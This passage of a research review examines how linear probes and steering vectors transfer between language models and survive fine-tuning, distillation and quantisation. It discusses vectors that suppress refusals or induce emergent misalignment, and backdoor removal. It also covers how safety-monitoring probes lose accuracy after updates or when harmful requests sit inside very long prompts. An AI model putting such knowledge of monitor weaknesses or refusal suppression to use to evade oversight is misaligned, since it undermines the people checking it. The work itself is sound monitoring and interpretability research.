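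Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, argue that two networks can be stitched together successfully without capturing similar information, though researchers have often interpreted successful stitching as evidence that they do. They trained one network to recognise ten plain colours and another to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale. They then fitted a map that made the digit network answer "0" for one colour, "1" for the next, and so on. The colour images contained no digits, yet the combination was 100 per cent accurate at every layer they tried, compared with 99 per cent for the digit network on its own task.

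Smith and colleagues obtained similar results without any front network. They generated one cluster of random vectors per class and stitched these into a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The accuracy was 97 per cent at the third block and 100 per cent at later ones, compared with 76 per cent for the original network on photographs. They also stitched a network for photographs to one that identifies birds from their songs, and at the last layer the combination was more accurate than the birdsong network on its own task.

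The researchers argue that stitching works when the classes form well-separated clusters. If ten cluster centres are linearly independent, a matrix can map them to any ten points. A map fitted with labels can therefore send the cluster for red to wherever the digit network represents 0, even if the two have nothing in common. Accuracy fell as the researchers added noise and the random clusters began to overlap, which supports this explanation. Some stitches failed, including one from a network trained to rely on shape to one trained on ordinary photographs. Failure is also hard to interpret, because training may have missed a better map.

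The criticism is strongest for maps fitted with labels. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) distinguish three ways to fit the map: on the correct labels, on the second network's own predictions, or directly on its hidden states. They consider the first two too lenient because the map can exploit irregularities in how the networks decide. Matching hidden states may be too strict, because it also penalises errors in directions that later layers don't use. Chen and colleagues, like Sadeghi and Becker, matched hidden states on text without concept labels. A map is less likely to succeed at this by accident, because it has to predict the hidden states of thousands of different texts, while the map in the colour experiment only had to rearrange ten clusters.

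Athanasiadis and colleagues also propose a stricter test. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the first network represents it almost exactly as it represents the original. They fit the map on these artificial images, using the second network's responses to them as the target, and test it on ordinary images. If the networks rely on the same features, the second network should also represent each artificial image like its original, and the map should work. If one relies on colour and the other on shape, the second network's responses to the artificial images will be misleading targets, and the stitched model should do badly. The test exposed differences that ordinary stitching had missed. It has so far been used only on image classifiers, and creating such inputs would be harder for text, which consists of discrete tokens.

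### Controls for a fitted map

Several controls can show whether a converted vector works because the models share a concept or for some other reason.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Fit the map on neutral text without concept labels | The map learned the concept from the labels |
| Fit the map on shuffled pairs, matching each text with a different one | Any map of this kind would produce the effect |
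| Steer with a random vector that has the same side effects | Any push of this strength changes the behaviour |
| Shuffle the concept labels before computing the source vector | Converted vectors resemble the target's own whatever the concept |
| Stitch from a network with random weights | Fitting the map does most of the work |

Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on word pairs that had been shuffled so they no longer matched. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes using a network with random weights to measure how much unwanted learning happens in the map itself.

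The random vector is important because some behaviours change easily. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards answering "I don't know" to questions they had answered wrongly and inconsistently. Within a single model, the mean difference raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 18 to 44 percentage points, and a random vector with the same side effects raised it by 1 to 9 points. Without this comparison, a converted vector that raised the share by 9 points might look like a partial success.

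Cosine similarity alone is a poor test of a converted vector, and the vector's effect on behaviour is better evidence of transfer. When Sadeghi and Becker shuffled the labels, the 95th percentile of cosine similarity between the resulting vectors and the target model's own mean difference was still 0.66 for the worst pair. The real converted vectors were more similar than their shuffled counterparts in 10 of 12 cases. The other two, both sentiment vectors converted for Gemma, had slightly negative cosine similarities (−0.17 and −0.02) but still had about 70 per cent of the steering effect of Gemma's own vectors.

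Fitting the map on neutral text makes a successful transfer more convincing but a failed one harder to interpret. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48 to 70 per cent of the variance in the target's hidden states on new neutral text, but only 13 to 47 per cent on texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A converted vector may therefore lose some of its effect because the map is inaccurate on text about the concept, even if the two models represent the concept in the same way.

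## How well do steering vectors work on separately trained models?

A steering vector converted with a linear map usually pushes the target model towards the intended behaviour. Estimates of its effect range from less than half to nearly all of the effect of the target model's own vector. The highest estimates come from maps fitted on examples of the concept being steered, which is an easier test than steering a concept the map wasn't fitted on.

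### Maps fitted on the concept

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) transferred vectors for eleven concepts between three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2). For seven of the concepts, they used two-choice questions about traits such as corrigibility (accepting changes to one's goals) and myopic reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later). They steered with the mean difference and measured the probability of the answer that shows the trait.

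On these questions, the converted vectors did about as well as the target model's own. Llama 2's own corrigibility vector and the vectors converted from Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 all raised the probability from 64 to 91 per cent. Across all 42 combinations of trait, source and target, the results from converted vectors and the target's own vectors differed by at most 2.1 percentage points. On a separate test of harmfulness, the unsteered models produced harmful text in 0 to 4 per cent of cases. Their own vectors raised this to 88 to 100 per cent, and converted vectors to 88 to 98 per cent.

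However, Huang and colleagues fitted each map by least squares, with no penalty on large entries, on the same texts they used to compute the vector. When there are fewer texts than coordinates in the source model's hidden states, such a map can normally reproduce the target's hidden states on those texts exactly. The converted mean difference then equals the target's own mean difference, regardless of what the source model has learned.

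Suppose there are only two texts. The source model represents the positive one as (1, 0, 0) and the negative one as (0, 1, 0), and the target model represents them as (5, 2) and (1, 1). A linear map that sends each source state to its counterpart also sends the source's mean difference, (1, −1, 0), to the target's, (4, 1). The same would be true of any two linearly independent source states, even random ones. This effect could explain the close agreement on the seven traits.

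In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting the map on texts about one concept and using it to convert the vector for another. They report that this also works, and conclude that different concepts share one map. This is better evidence, but the seven traits all use the same two-choice format, so a map fitted on one trait was fitted on texts very similar in form to those for the others. They also report that vectors from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters can steer one with 7 billion.

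Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, focused on removing backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off. They mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder as the map. According to Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Oozeer's team trained the autoencoder on the same data as the steering vectors and got mixed or negative results for linear maps with an offset. A nonlinear map can fit its training texts even more flexibly than a matrix can, so good results on those texts are weaker evidence that the models share a concept.

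### Small models steering large ones

Bello and colleagues fitted their map on ten million tokens of general text, plus ordinary chat conversations for the chat models, without labelled examples of the concepts. The two models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, share a vocabulary. The researchers propose that models with the same vocabulary and training data combine the same underlying features, so that a matrix and an offset can convert one model's hidden states into the other's.

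Their clearest test used refusal. They subtracted the mean hidden state on harmful requests from the mean on harmless instructions, and added the resulting vector while the model answered harmful requests. GPT-4.1 judged whether the answers were harmless. Over a range of strengths, the converted vector suppressed refusals about as well as the target model's own vector. But with only 15 answers at each strength, the test could not have detected a small difference.

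They also used 13 sets of two-choice questions, on topics from narcissism to deontology. For each question, they measured the difference between the logits of the two answers, once while steering the 9-billion-parameter model with its own vector and once with the converted one. The average correlation between the two measurements ranged from 0.73 for myopic reward to 0.98. But because the same model answers the same questions both times, the correlation would be 1 for any two vectors at a steering strength of zero, and still high at low strengths. A comparison with random vectors would show how much of the correlation comes from the questions.

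Bello and colleagues also appear to convert the vectors incorrectly. They give the converted vector as Av + p, where A is the matrix and p the offset, but the offset cancels in steering, so it should be Av alone. Leaving p in adds the same extra component to every converted vector. For example, if Av is (1, 0) and p is (0, 3), scaling their sum to length 1 gives about (0.32, 0.95), which keeps less than a third of the intended push. The refusal vector worked, so the offset cannot have dominated it, but it may have weakened some of the others.

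As evidence for shared features, the researchers compared dictionaries from sparse autoencoders trained on the two models. They used least squares to predict the smaller model's dictionary from the larger one's, and considered the error of about 114 low. Each dictionary has 16,384 entries. If every entry has length 1, as is common, the smaller model's dictionary has a total size of √16,384 = 128. With 3,584 free coefficients for each coordinate it predicts, the fit would reduce the error to about 113 even if the dictionaries were unrelated. The comparison therefore provides little support for shared features, and the main evidence for them is the steering results.

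Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted their map by least squares on the unembeddings of 100,000 tokens, which required no texts. They then applied it to steering vectors from earlier layers. (LM-Steer, a forerunner from 2023, also used a model's output word vectors.) They converted vectors only between models of the same family, for instance from the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models to the 8-billion one. For most of the seven traits that Huang and colleagues also used, increasing the strength of the converted vector changed the target's answers in much the same way as increasing the strength of its own vector. In GPT-2 models of different sizes, subtracting a converted toxicity vector usually reduced toxic text about as much as subtracting the model's own.

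This success is somewhat surprising, because unembeddings follow the conversion rule for probes, which suits steering vectors only if the map is close to a rotation with rescaling. Within these two families, it may be close enough. Lee and colleagues found that the cosine similarities between 20,000 tokens correlated strongly across most model sizes. When they converted a myopic-reward vector from the 8-billion to the 3-billion-parameter model, the tokens with the closest unembeddings included "straightforward", "simpler" and "immediate", which suit a preference for quick rewards. The similarities between tokens correlated much less across the sizes of Gemma 2, and the researchers did not report steering results for that family.

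The models in each of these pairs come from the same family and probably share much of their training data, so transfer between families is a harder test. In Murphy and Brostow's small experiment with traits, vectors converted between families had on average 57 per cent of the effect of the target model's own vectors.

### The best probe is not the best steering vector

Before comparing transfer between families, Sadeghi and Becker asked whether the same direction is best for probing and steering within a single model. They used the regularised discriminant, (Σ + λI)⁻¹v, whose direction approaches that of the mean difference v as λ grows. They tried 13 values of λ from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, where τ is the average variance within a class, as well as the mean difference itself. They tested each direction as a probe and as a steering vector.

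For truthfulness and sentiment in all three models, the best probes had λ between τ and 3τ, and the strongest steering vectors had λ between 10τ and 316τ. In a separate test at ten depths, directions closer to the mean difference steered better in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer at all.

The best direction for a probe can differ from the best direction for steering. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state is the sum of sentiment and topic, and the second is topic alone. The best probe for sentiment is (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate removes the topic. But steering along (1, −1) also changes the second coordinate, which encodes only topic. If both classes cover the same topics on average, the difference between their means is (1, 0). A step along the probe direction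 moves the hidden state only 71 per cent as far along (1, 0) as a step of the same length along the mean difference.

Sadeghi and Becker tested this explanation by assuming that a push affects behaviour only through its component along the mean difference. At λ = τ, the directions had a cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the limit on side effects allowed a somewhat stronger push. If the assumption were right, the directions would have had 33 to 63 per cent of the mean difference's effect. The measured effects were 21 to 64 per cent for truthfulness, but 76 to 100 per cent for sentiment.

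The sentiment result depends on whether the probe and the steering use the same text. The probe's input was up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the steering prompt for both, the direction at λ = τ changed sentiment only 22 to 54 per cent as much as the mean difference did. An intermediate direction had steered sentiment 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than the mean difference in the original setting, but with matched texts this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. So a good probe is often a poor steering vector, but it isn't settled which direction steers best.

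### Transfer between three families

Sadeghi and Becker then converted vectors between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B in all six directions, using their maps fitted on Wikipedia sentences and the appropriate rule for each kind of vector. The table shows each converted vector's performance as a percentage of that of the target model's own vector. For probes, performance is AUROC above 0.5. For mean differences, it is the steering effect when both vectors have the same side effect on neutral text.

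| Source and target | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81 | 64 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama to Gemma | 89 | 44 | 86 | 72 |
| Qwen to Llama | 83 | 54 | 91 | 65 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88 | 53 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma to Llama | 91 | 62 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89 | 69 | 91 | 81 |

Every converted mean difference moved the target model in the intended direction. This is considerable evidence of shared structure, since the models come from different developers and the maps were learned without labels. Probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of their performance, and steering vectors kept 44 to 93 per cent of their effect. Steering vectors kept a smaller share than probes in 11 of the 12 cases, all except sentiment from Llama to Qwen.

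The researchers saw the same pattern for a third concept, whether a model is unable to answer a factual question. Converted probes kept 89 to 96 per cent of their performance. On uncertain errors, converted steering vectors increased "I don't know" answers by 30 to 79 per cent as much as the target's own vector did. But the labels came from each model's own answers and agreed only moderately between models, so the source and target vectors may represent partly different things.

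Most of the main results are inconclusive by Sadeghi and Becker's own criteria. Before the experiment, they decided to count 80 per cent or more as strong sharing and less than 50 per cent as weak. Of the twelve cases, only truthfulness from Llama to Gemma was strong for the probe and weak for steering. Sentiment from Llama to Qwen and from Gemma to Qwen was strong for both. The other nine cases fit neither pattern, mostly because steering fell between the two thresholds. The cases are also not independent, because each of the three models appears in eight of them.

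The choice of AUROC also makes the probes look better. An AUROC near 1 can hide a substantial loss, as one can see from d′, the distance between the mean scores of the two classes in standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, then

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of 2.66 gives an AUROC of 0.97. Reducing d′ by a third, to 1.77, still gives 0.895, which is 84 per cent of the original AUROC above chance. Measured by d′, the converted probes kept only 65 to 79 per cent of the separation. They were still ahead of steering in all six truthfulness cases, but in only three of the six for sentiment. So the evidence that probes transfer better is reasonably consistent for truthfulness and weak for sentiment.

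### Why might steering vectors lose more?

Sadeghi and Becker suggest that the models may agree more on how to read a concept than on how to change it, but acknowledge that part of the loss may come from the maps. For truthfulness and sentiment, one can make the role of the map more precise. Both models processed the same labelled texts, and for each text the target's hidden state is

h′ = Mh + b + e,

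where M is the map's matrix, b its offset and e its error on that text. Now average over the positive texts and subtract the average over the negative ones. The offset cancels, which leaves

v′ = Mv + (mean error on positive texts − mean error on negative texts).

If the map fitted the concept texts perfectly, the converted vector Mv would equal the target's own mean difference v′, so it would have 100 per cent of the steering effect of v′. Differences in how the two models' later layers use the concept could not lower this figure, because both vectors are added at the same layer of the same target model. If the effect is smaller, the map's error must differ between positive and negative texts.

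The error could still come from the training text, since Wikipedia sentences may provide too little information about the directions that matter for truthfulness or sentiment. Better text would help in that case. But the two models may represent the concept in ways that no single matrix can relate, and more text would not remove that error.

The same error could plausibly hurt a steering vector more than a probe. An error in a converted probe affects the scores only if hidden states vary along the mistaken direction. An error in a steering vector pushes the model along that direction on every text, which uses up part of the permitted side effect. Suppose all directions cause equal side effects, and a push changes behaviour only through its component along the target's own vector. A converted vector with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the target's own vector would then have 60 per cent of that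 vector's effect. In ten of the twelve cases, the similarities were between 0.53 and 0.81, roughly in line with the measured losses.

The two sentiment vectors converted for Gemma do not fit this account, since they steered well despite slightly negative similarities. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to Gemma's own mean difference, most of which lies along directions unrelated to sentiment. Used as a probe, that mean difference has an AUROC of only 0.63. The converted vectors point away from the unrelated directions but align with the part of the mean difference that distinguishes positive from negative reviews.

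The accuracy of the maps explains only some of the variation in how much of their effect the steering vectors kept. The maps fitted sentiment texts better than truthfulness texts, and sentiment vectors also kept more of their effect. Among the truthfulness cases, however, the vector that kept the least of its effect came from the map that explained the most variance (Llama to Gemma, 26 per cent), and the vector that kept the most came from the map that explained the least (Gemma to Qwen, 13 per cent). Explained variance depends mainly on directions in which hidden states vary a lot, and these need not be the ones that matter for truthfulness.

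A better test would refit the maps on unlabelled questions with answers, or on unlabelled reviews. These texts would have to differ from those used to compute the vectors, or the map could reproduce the target's mean difference, as in the two-text example. If the error on new texts fell and steering approached the level of the target's own vector, the original training text would have been the problem. If the error levelled off well above zero even with plenty of data, the models' representations would differ in a way that a matrix cannot correct. A nonlinear map could then show whether the relation is curved or the information is missing.

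It would also help to steer with a rotation fitted on the same texts. Ridge regression shrinks the directions it predicts poorly, which can tilt a converted vector towards the ones it predicts well. A rotation avoids this because it doesn't shrink any direction. Sadeghi and Becker tried a rotation for probes, and it did about as well as ridge regression in 10 of the 12 cases, but they did not use it for steering.

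None of these tests would show whether two models use a concept in the same way. That requires comparing a vector's effects in the source model, including side effects, with those of its converted version in the target model. In Murphy and Brostow's comparison of word vectors, the side effects agreed only moderately between models.

The choice of source vector also matters. When Sadeghi and Becker converted the direction with λ = 10τ instead of the mean difference, the converted vector had a larger effect on sentiment in all six pairs, at 79 to 120 per cent of the effect of the target's own mean difference. But the target's own direction at 10τ also steers sentiment better than its mean difference, and the converted vectors had only 63 to 85 per cent of that direction's effect, so the improvement does not show that this direction matches more closely between models. For truthfulness, the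 change improved steering in two pairs and made little difference or worsened it in the other four.

### Unreliable steering within one model

A converted vector that matches the target's own is useful only if the target's own vector works. Tan and colleagues (2024), whose questions Bello and colleagues used, found that steering vectors can be unreliable even in the model they came from. Huang and colleagues' results contain several examples. Llama 2's own vector for myopic reward was meant to raise the probability of the short-sighted answer, but slightly lowered it, from 74.6 to 73.3 per cent. The converted vectors gave 73.0 and 73.6 per cent, so they nearly matched Llama 2's own vector but also failed to raise the probability.

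The result can also depend on how it is measured. In all three models, the model's own refusal vector raised the probability of choosing the refusing answer on two-choice questions by 2 to 14 percentage points. But when the models wrote free answers and GPT-4o mini rated them for refusal from 0 to 10, the same vectors lowered the average score in every model. The drop was small in Llama 2 (from 2.10 to 2.07) and larger in Qwen2 (from 2.84 to 2.22). Some of this may be noise, since each trait had 50 test questions. Still, success on two-choice questions is weak evidence that a vector will change what a model writes.

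A steering vector's effect also depends on the prompt and the layer. When Sadeghi and Becker removed an instruction from their truthfulness prompt and replaced a space with a line break, the effect of Gemma's own mean difference fell by about two-thirds. With the original prompt, moving from layer 21 to layer 27 of Gemma's 48 layers reduced the effect by 92 per cent.

Transfer can also look better than it is when the target model's own vector steers weakly, because dividing by a small effect gives a large percentage. When Sadeghi and Becker steered for truthfulness with directions near the best probe instead of the mean difference, three converted vectors had 160 to 270 per cent of the effect of the target's own. But the target models' own probe directions hardly steered at all, so these percentages are weak evidence of how well the vectors transferred. Interpreting such a percentage therefore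 requires knowing the size of the target's own effect and how the unsteered model behaves.

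## Do probes survive fine-tuning, distillation and quantisation?

An updated model starts from the weights of the model it replaces, so an old probe may work on it without conversion. The training loss doesn't favour any orientation of the residual stream, so nothing in the loss pushes further training to rotate the stream. Quantisation only rounds the weights and is meant to leave the outputs unchanged.

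Suppose a text has hidden state h in the old model and h + δ in the updated one. The old probe's score, w·h, then changes by w·δ. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can fall only if w·δ differs between texts by enough to change that order.

### Twelve updates to two models

Duan measured these losses for two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan trained four kinds of linear probe to detect harmful prompts, personal information, high-stakes situations (in synthetic examples), and requests that a model should refuse. The refusal data came from XSTest, which contrasts unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound similar, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Each probe used the hidden state of the prompt's last token at one of six layers. Duan trained five versions of each probe on different subsamples, froze them, and applied them to the updated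 models.

Five of the twelve updates were quantisation methods, three of them available only for Qwen. The others used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. A rank-16 adapter, as used here, has about 131,000 trainable numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Duan trained three adapters per model, for general instructions, refusal, and removing personal information from text. Each counted as two updates, because Duan tested it both as a separate component and merged into the weights. The last update, QLoRA, trained a refusal adapter on a model already quantised to 4 bits.

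| Update | Median change in AUROC | Drop of 0.05 or more | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (five methods) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Each percentage is a share of combinations of model, probe, layer, update and subsample. The 1,680 combinations with fine-tuning involve only eight trained adapters, four per model, so they provide less independent evidence than 1,680 separate fine-tuning runs would. Still, the difference between fine-tuning and quantisation is large and appears in both models.

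The damage depended heavily on what the probe detected. Judging by Duan's figures, fine-tuning pushed about 43 per cent of the personal-information probes below an AUROC of 0.70, compared with about 6 per cent of the harmfulness and high-stakes probes and none of the XSTest probes. The personal-information probes also started lower, with a median of 0.85, so a smaller drop was enough to put them below 0.70. Duan suggests that personal information is a fine detail that fine-tuning displaces easily, and that training on such text may have added to the damage. But in a smaller comparison, these probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 whether the update concerned privacy or safety, so training on personal information is unlikely to be the main cause.

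AUROC can understate how much an update damages a deployed monitor, which has to keep false alarms rare. Across all updates, the median AUROC of the high-stakes probes fell by only 0.014. But at a threshold that flags 1 per cent of negative examples, the median share of positive examples they caught fell by 12 percentage points.

Duan also tried to predict the losses from information available before an update, such as the type of update, the probe's task and layer, its original AUROC, and the distance between the two class means. For held-out types of update, the predicted and actual losses had an average rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a held-out model, the advantage was small (0.67 against 0.64). Using only the update, task, layer and model gave most of the accuracy. Such predictions can help a company decide which probes to check first,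 but they are not a substitute for checking them.

### Repairing a probe without labels

In 42 tests, probes refitted on the updated model recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUROC. The information was usually still in the hidden states, but the old probe no longer matched its direction. Duan's repair corrects this mismatch without labels:

1. Run unlabelled prompts, separate from the probe's own data, through the old and the updated model.
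2. Fit a map A that converts each new hidden state h′ back into the old one, h, at the probe's layer.
3. Apply the old probe to Ah′ instead of h′.

This is mapped transfer with a reverse map. If A is a matrix, the repaired probe is Aᵀw. The map doesn't depend on which concept is probed, so one map can work for every probe at that layer.

In this experiment, 111 of 216 combinations needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them by Duan's lenient criterion, which required a probe to recover half its lost AUROC or exceed 0.70. Typical results were much better. The personal-information probes returned to an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, although Duan reports only the best label-free result in each case. Maps fitted on mismatched prompts made the probes worse, so the improvement depended on matching the two models' hidden states.

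Duan concludes that no probe needed its scores recalibrated, but the experiment could not have detected such a need. Recalibration normally rescales the scores without changing their order, so it has no effect on AUROC. A company would still have to check whether the old threshold works for the repaired probe.

The same drift can mislead researchers who use a frozen probe for measurement. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits probes for true and false statements on an unmodified model and applies them to later fine-tuning checkpoints to measure changes in belief. A change in score could mean that the model's beliefs have changed, or only that the probe no longer matches the model's representations. Refitting the probe at a few checkpoints would help distinguish the two.

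### Distilled and instruction-tuned models

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested much heavier updates and found almost no loss. The study trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's instruction-tuned chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had distilled from its larger R1 model. Here distillation meant fine-tuning the smaller model on 800,000 samples curated with R1, rather than training it to match R1's token probabilities.

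The probes used the average hidden state over the last eight tokens of a prompt. Tsatsos trained them on XSTest, then tested them on types of prompt left out of training and on 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful from OR-Bench. The table gives the AUROC of each base model's probe on all three models.

| Base model | XSTest: base | Distilled | Instruction-tuned | OR-Bench: base | Distilled | Instruction-tuned |
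|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.872 | 0.747 | 0.737 | 0.763 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.925 | 0.669 | 0.711 | 0.693 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.926 | 0.702 | 0.713 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.938 | 0.840 | 0.825 | 0.851 |

The largest loss is 0.015, and most of the changes are gains, partly because the classes were easier to separate in the successors. On XSTest, probes trained on the successors scored 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the transferred probes. The transferred probes therefore missed some of the available information, but the greater separation roughly made up for it.

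In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tried models trained from the same base models by reinforcement learning alone. Their hidden states had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, and the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002. These models had changed too little to test whether a probe survives a larger change.

### How a probe can survive a rotation

The distilled models' hidden states had changed considerably. Tsatsos put the original and trained models' coordinates on the same scale, then measured how far the direction from the mean hidden state for safe prompts to the mean for unsafe prompts had rotated. It had rotated 31 to 35 degrees after distillation and 17 to 34 degrees after instruction tuning. Unrelated directions in a space this large would be nearly 90 degrees apart, so much of the original direction remained. Distillation rotated directions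 for labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", by similar amounts.

A probe's scores don't change when activations move perpendicular to its direction. Suppose that in the base model, safe prompts have a mean activation of (0, 0), unsafe prompts have a mean of (2, 0), and the probe is (1, 0). If an update moves the unsafe mean to (2, 1.2), the difference between the means rotates by 31 degrees. The probe still gives the two classes average scores of 0 and 2, because its weight on the second coordinate is zero.

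If the unsafe mean instead rotated 31 degrees around the safe mean, staying the same distance from it, it would be at (1.71, 1.03). The gap between the average scores would shrink to 86 per cent of its original size. Even then, if the scores were normally distributed and their spread didn't change, an AUROC of 0.90 would fall only to 0.86.

The old probes kept 88 to 98 per cent of the separation that the distilled models' own probes achieved, more than the 82 to 86 per cent that the angles alone predicted. This suggests that some of the rotation was in directions that do not affect the probes' output. But the estimates are imprecise, and Tsatsos found no consistent difference for the instruction-tuned models.

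### Do the probes detect harm or alarming words?

A probe could also keep working after the model changes because it detects alarming words, which are still in the prompt. To test this, Tsatsos trained classifiers on the text alone. The best one counted sequences of three to five characters and had an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest. The base models' probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher, so they were using more than these character sequences.

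On OR-Bench, the text classifier had an AUROC of 0.640, and the probes beat it by between 0.03 (Llama) and 0.20 (Qwen2.5-32B). At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 59 to 81 per cent of the toxic prompts and at most 3 per cent of ordinary instructions, but they also flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Some of those prompts may be mislabelled, since the labels come from the benchmark's own moderation process.

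The probes therefore respond partly to whether a request sounds harmful. The fact that they still work on the successor models is good evidence that those models represent this mixture of real and apparent harm in a similar direction, but weaker evidence about how they represent harm itself. The text classifier is also a weak baseline, since it learned from only 450 prompts. A separate language model might judge the prompts as well as the probes do, without access to the monitored model's hidden states.

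The default threshold transferred less well than the AUROC. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68 per cent of the harmless but alarming prompts, an increase in false alarms that the AUROC alone would not have shown.

### Why do the studies disagree about fine-tuning?

In Duan's experiments, more than 40 per cent of probes lost at least 0.05 after fine-tuning, but none of the 16 comparisons in Tsatsos's table shows a loss that large. Duan's figure stays above 35 per cent for any cut-off from 0.03 to 0.07, so the choice of cut-off doesn't explain the difference. The amount of training doesn't explain it either, because Tsatsos's fine-tuning on 800,000 samples should disturb a model more than Duan's small adapter does.

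Both studies measure the change in AUROC from the original model, but Tsatsos averages over groups of prompts, which can hide large losses on individual groups. With a fixed layer, the Llama probe in that study lost only 0.019 on average after distillation, but 0.125 on prompts about historical events. Averaging explains at most part of the difference between the studies, because the median losses in Duan's study were also larger.

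The probe's task explains more of the difference between the two studies. Duan's XSTest probes were by far the most stable, with a median loss of 0.005 across all updates. After fine-tuning, at most 12 per cent of them lost 0.05 or more, compared with over 80 per cent of the personal-information probes. The two studies therefore largely agree on the prompts they share, and Tsatsos did not test the kind of probe that degraded most.

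However, Bakker and Louizos found larger losses on XSTest too. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on only 256 or 512 refusal examples, and ordinary probes lost 0.05 to 0.10 on average (their anchored probes lost less). They report means, whereas Duan reports medians, so a few badly affected layers would change their figures more. Even so, XSTest probes are evidently not stable under every kind of fine-tuning.

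Two other differences might matter. Duan's probes used the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, just before the model answers, while Tsatsos averaged over eight tokens of plain text. Fine-tuning on answers may change the hidden state more at the point where an answer begins. In 12 of Duan's tests, probes on the response lost 0.08, compared with 0.03 for probes on the prompt, which fits this explanation. Duan's XSTest probes also started from a median AUROC of 0.99, whereas Tsatsos's started near 0.9 because they were tested on unfamiliar types of prompt. A near-perfect probe has further to fall, and it may rely on details of its training prompts that fine-tuning easily disturbs. Running Duan's four kinds of probe on Tsatsos's models, with both ways of choosing tokens, would help separate these explanations.

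### Steering vectors

There is less evidence on steering vectors, and most of it concerns vectors taken from a fine-tuned model and added to its base model. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) used instructions describing tasks to extract task vectors from fine-tuned models, then added the vectors to the corresponding base models. In three of the base models, the vectors raised accuracy to nearly the level they achieved in the fine-tuned models.

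*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) subtracts a base model's hidden states from those of its fine-tuned version on the same prompts, then adds the resulting vector to the base model. This can induce emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour that extends well beyond the subject of the fine-tuning. The subtraction makes sense only if the two models share approximately the same coordinates, so the vector's success suggests that they do.

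Tsatsos's angles allow a rough prediction for the more practical case of using a base model's vector to steer its successor, because they describe a mean-difference direction. If steering works only through the component along the successor's own vector, the base model's vector would keep 82 to 96 per cent of its effect. But Tsatsos did no steering and measured the angles in rescaled coordinates. Fine-tuning may also change how later layers respond to steering, which these angles don't measure.

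### Probes in deployed systems

The probes that Kramár and colleagues developed for Gemini must work when the input changes as well as when the model does. Their main experiments kept the model fixed, as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and varied the prompts. A linear probe trained on short prompts missed 14 per cent of short requests for help with cyberattacks, but 99 per cent of those placed in very long prompts. This loss is far larger than is typical after fine-tuning. The linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a short request has little effect on the result. The design that the team selected for further tests instead uses the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, and it missed only 3 per cent of the requests in very long prompts.

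Duan's and Tsatsos's results may not hold for such designs. In a prompt of up to a million tokens, the highest average depends on a few extreme scores, so even a small shift after an update could cause many false alarms. When choosing a threshold, Kramár and colleagues weight false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. A check after an update would therefore need long harmless prompts as well as short labelled examples.

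Refitting such a probe may take less work than developing it did. Its labels describe the prompt, so they remain valid when the model changes, and Kramár and colleagues' training set had only 3,175 examples. A developer who has kept that data can run it through the new model and fit the probe again. If the labels describe the model's own behaviour, such as whether it complied with a request, the developer has to collect new ones. Realignment without labels could save the most work in that case, but the developer would still need some new labels to check that the repaired probe works.
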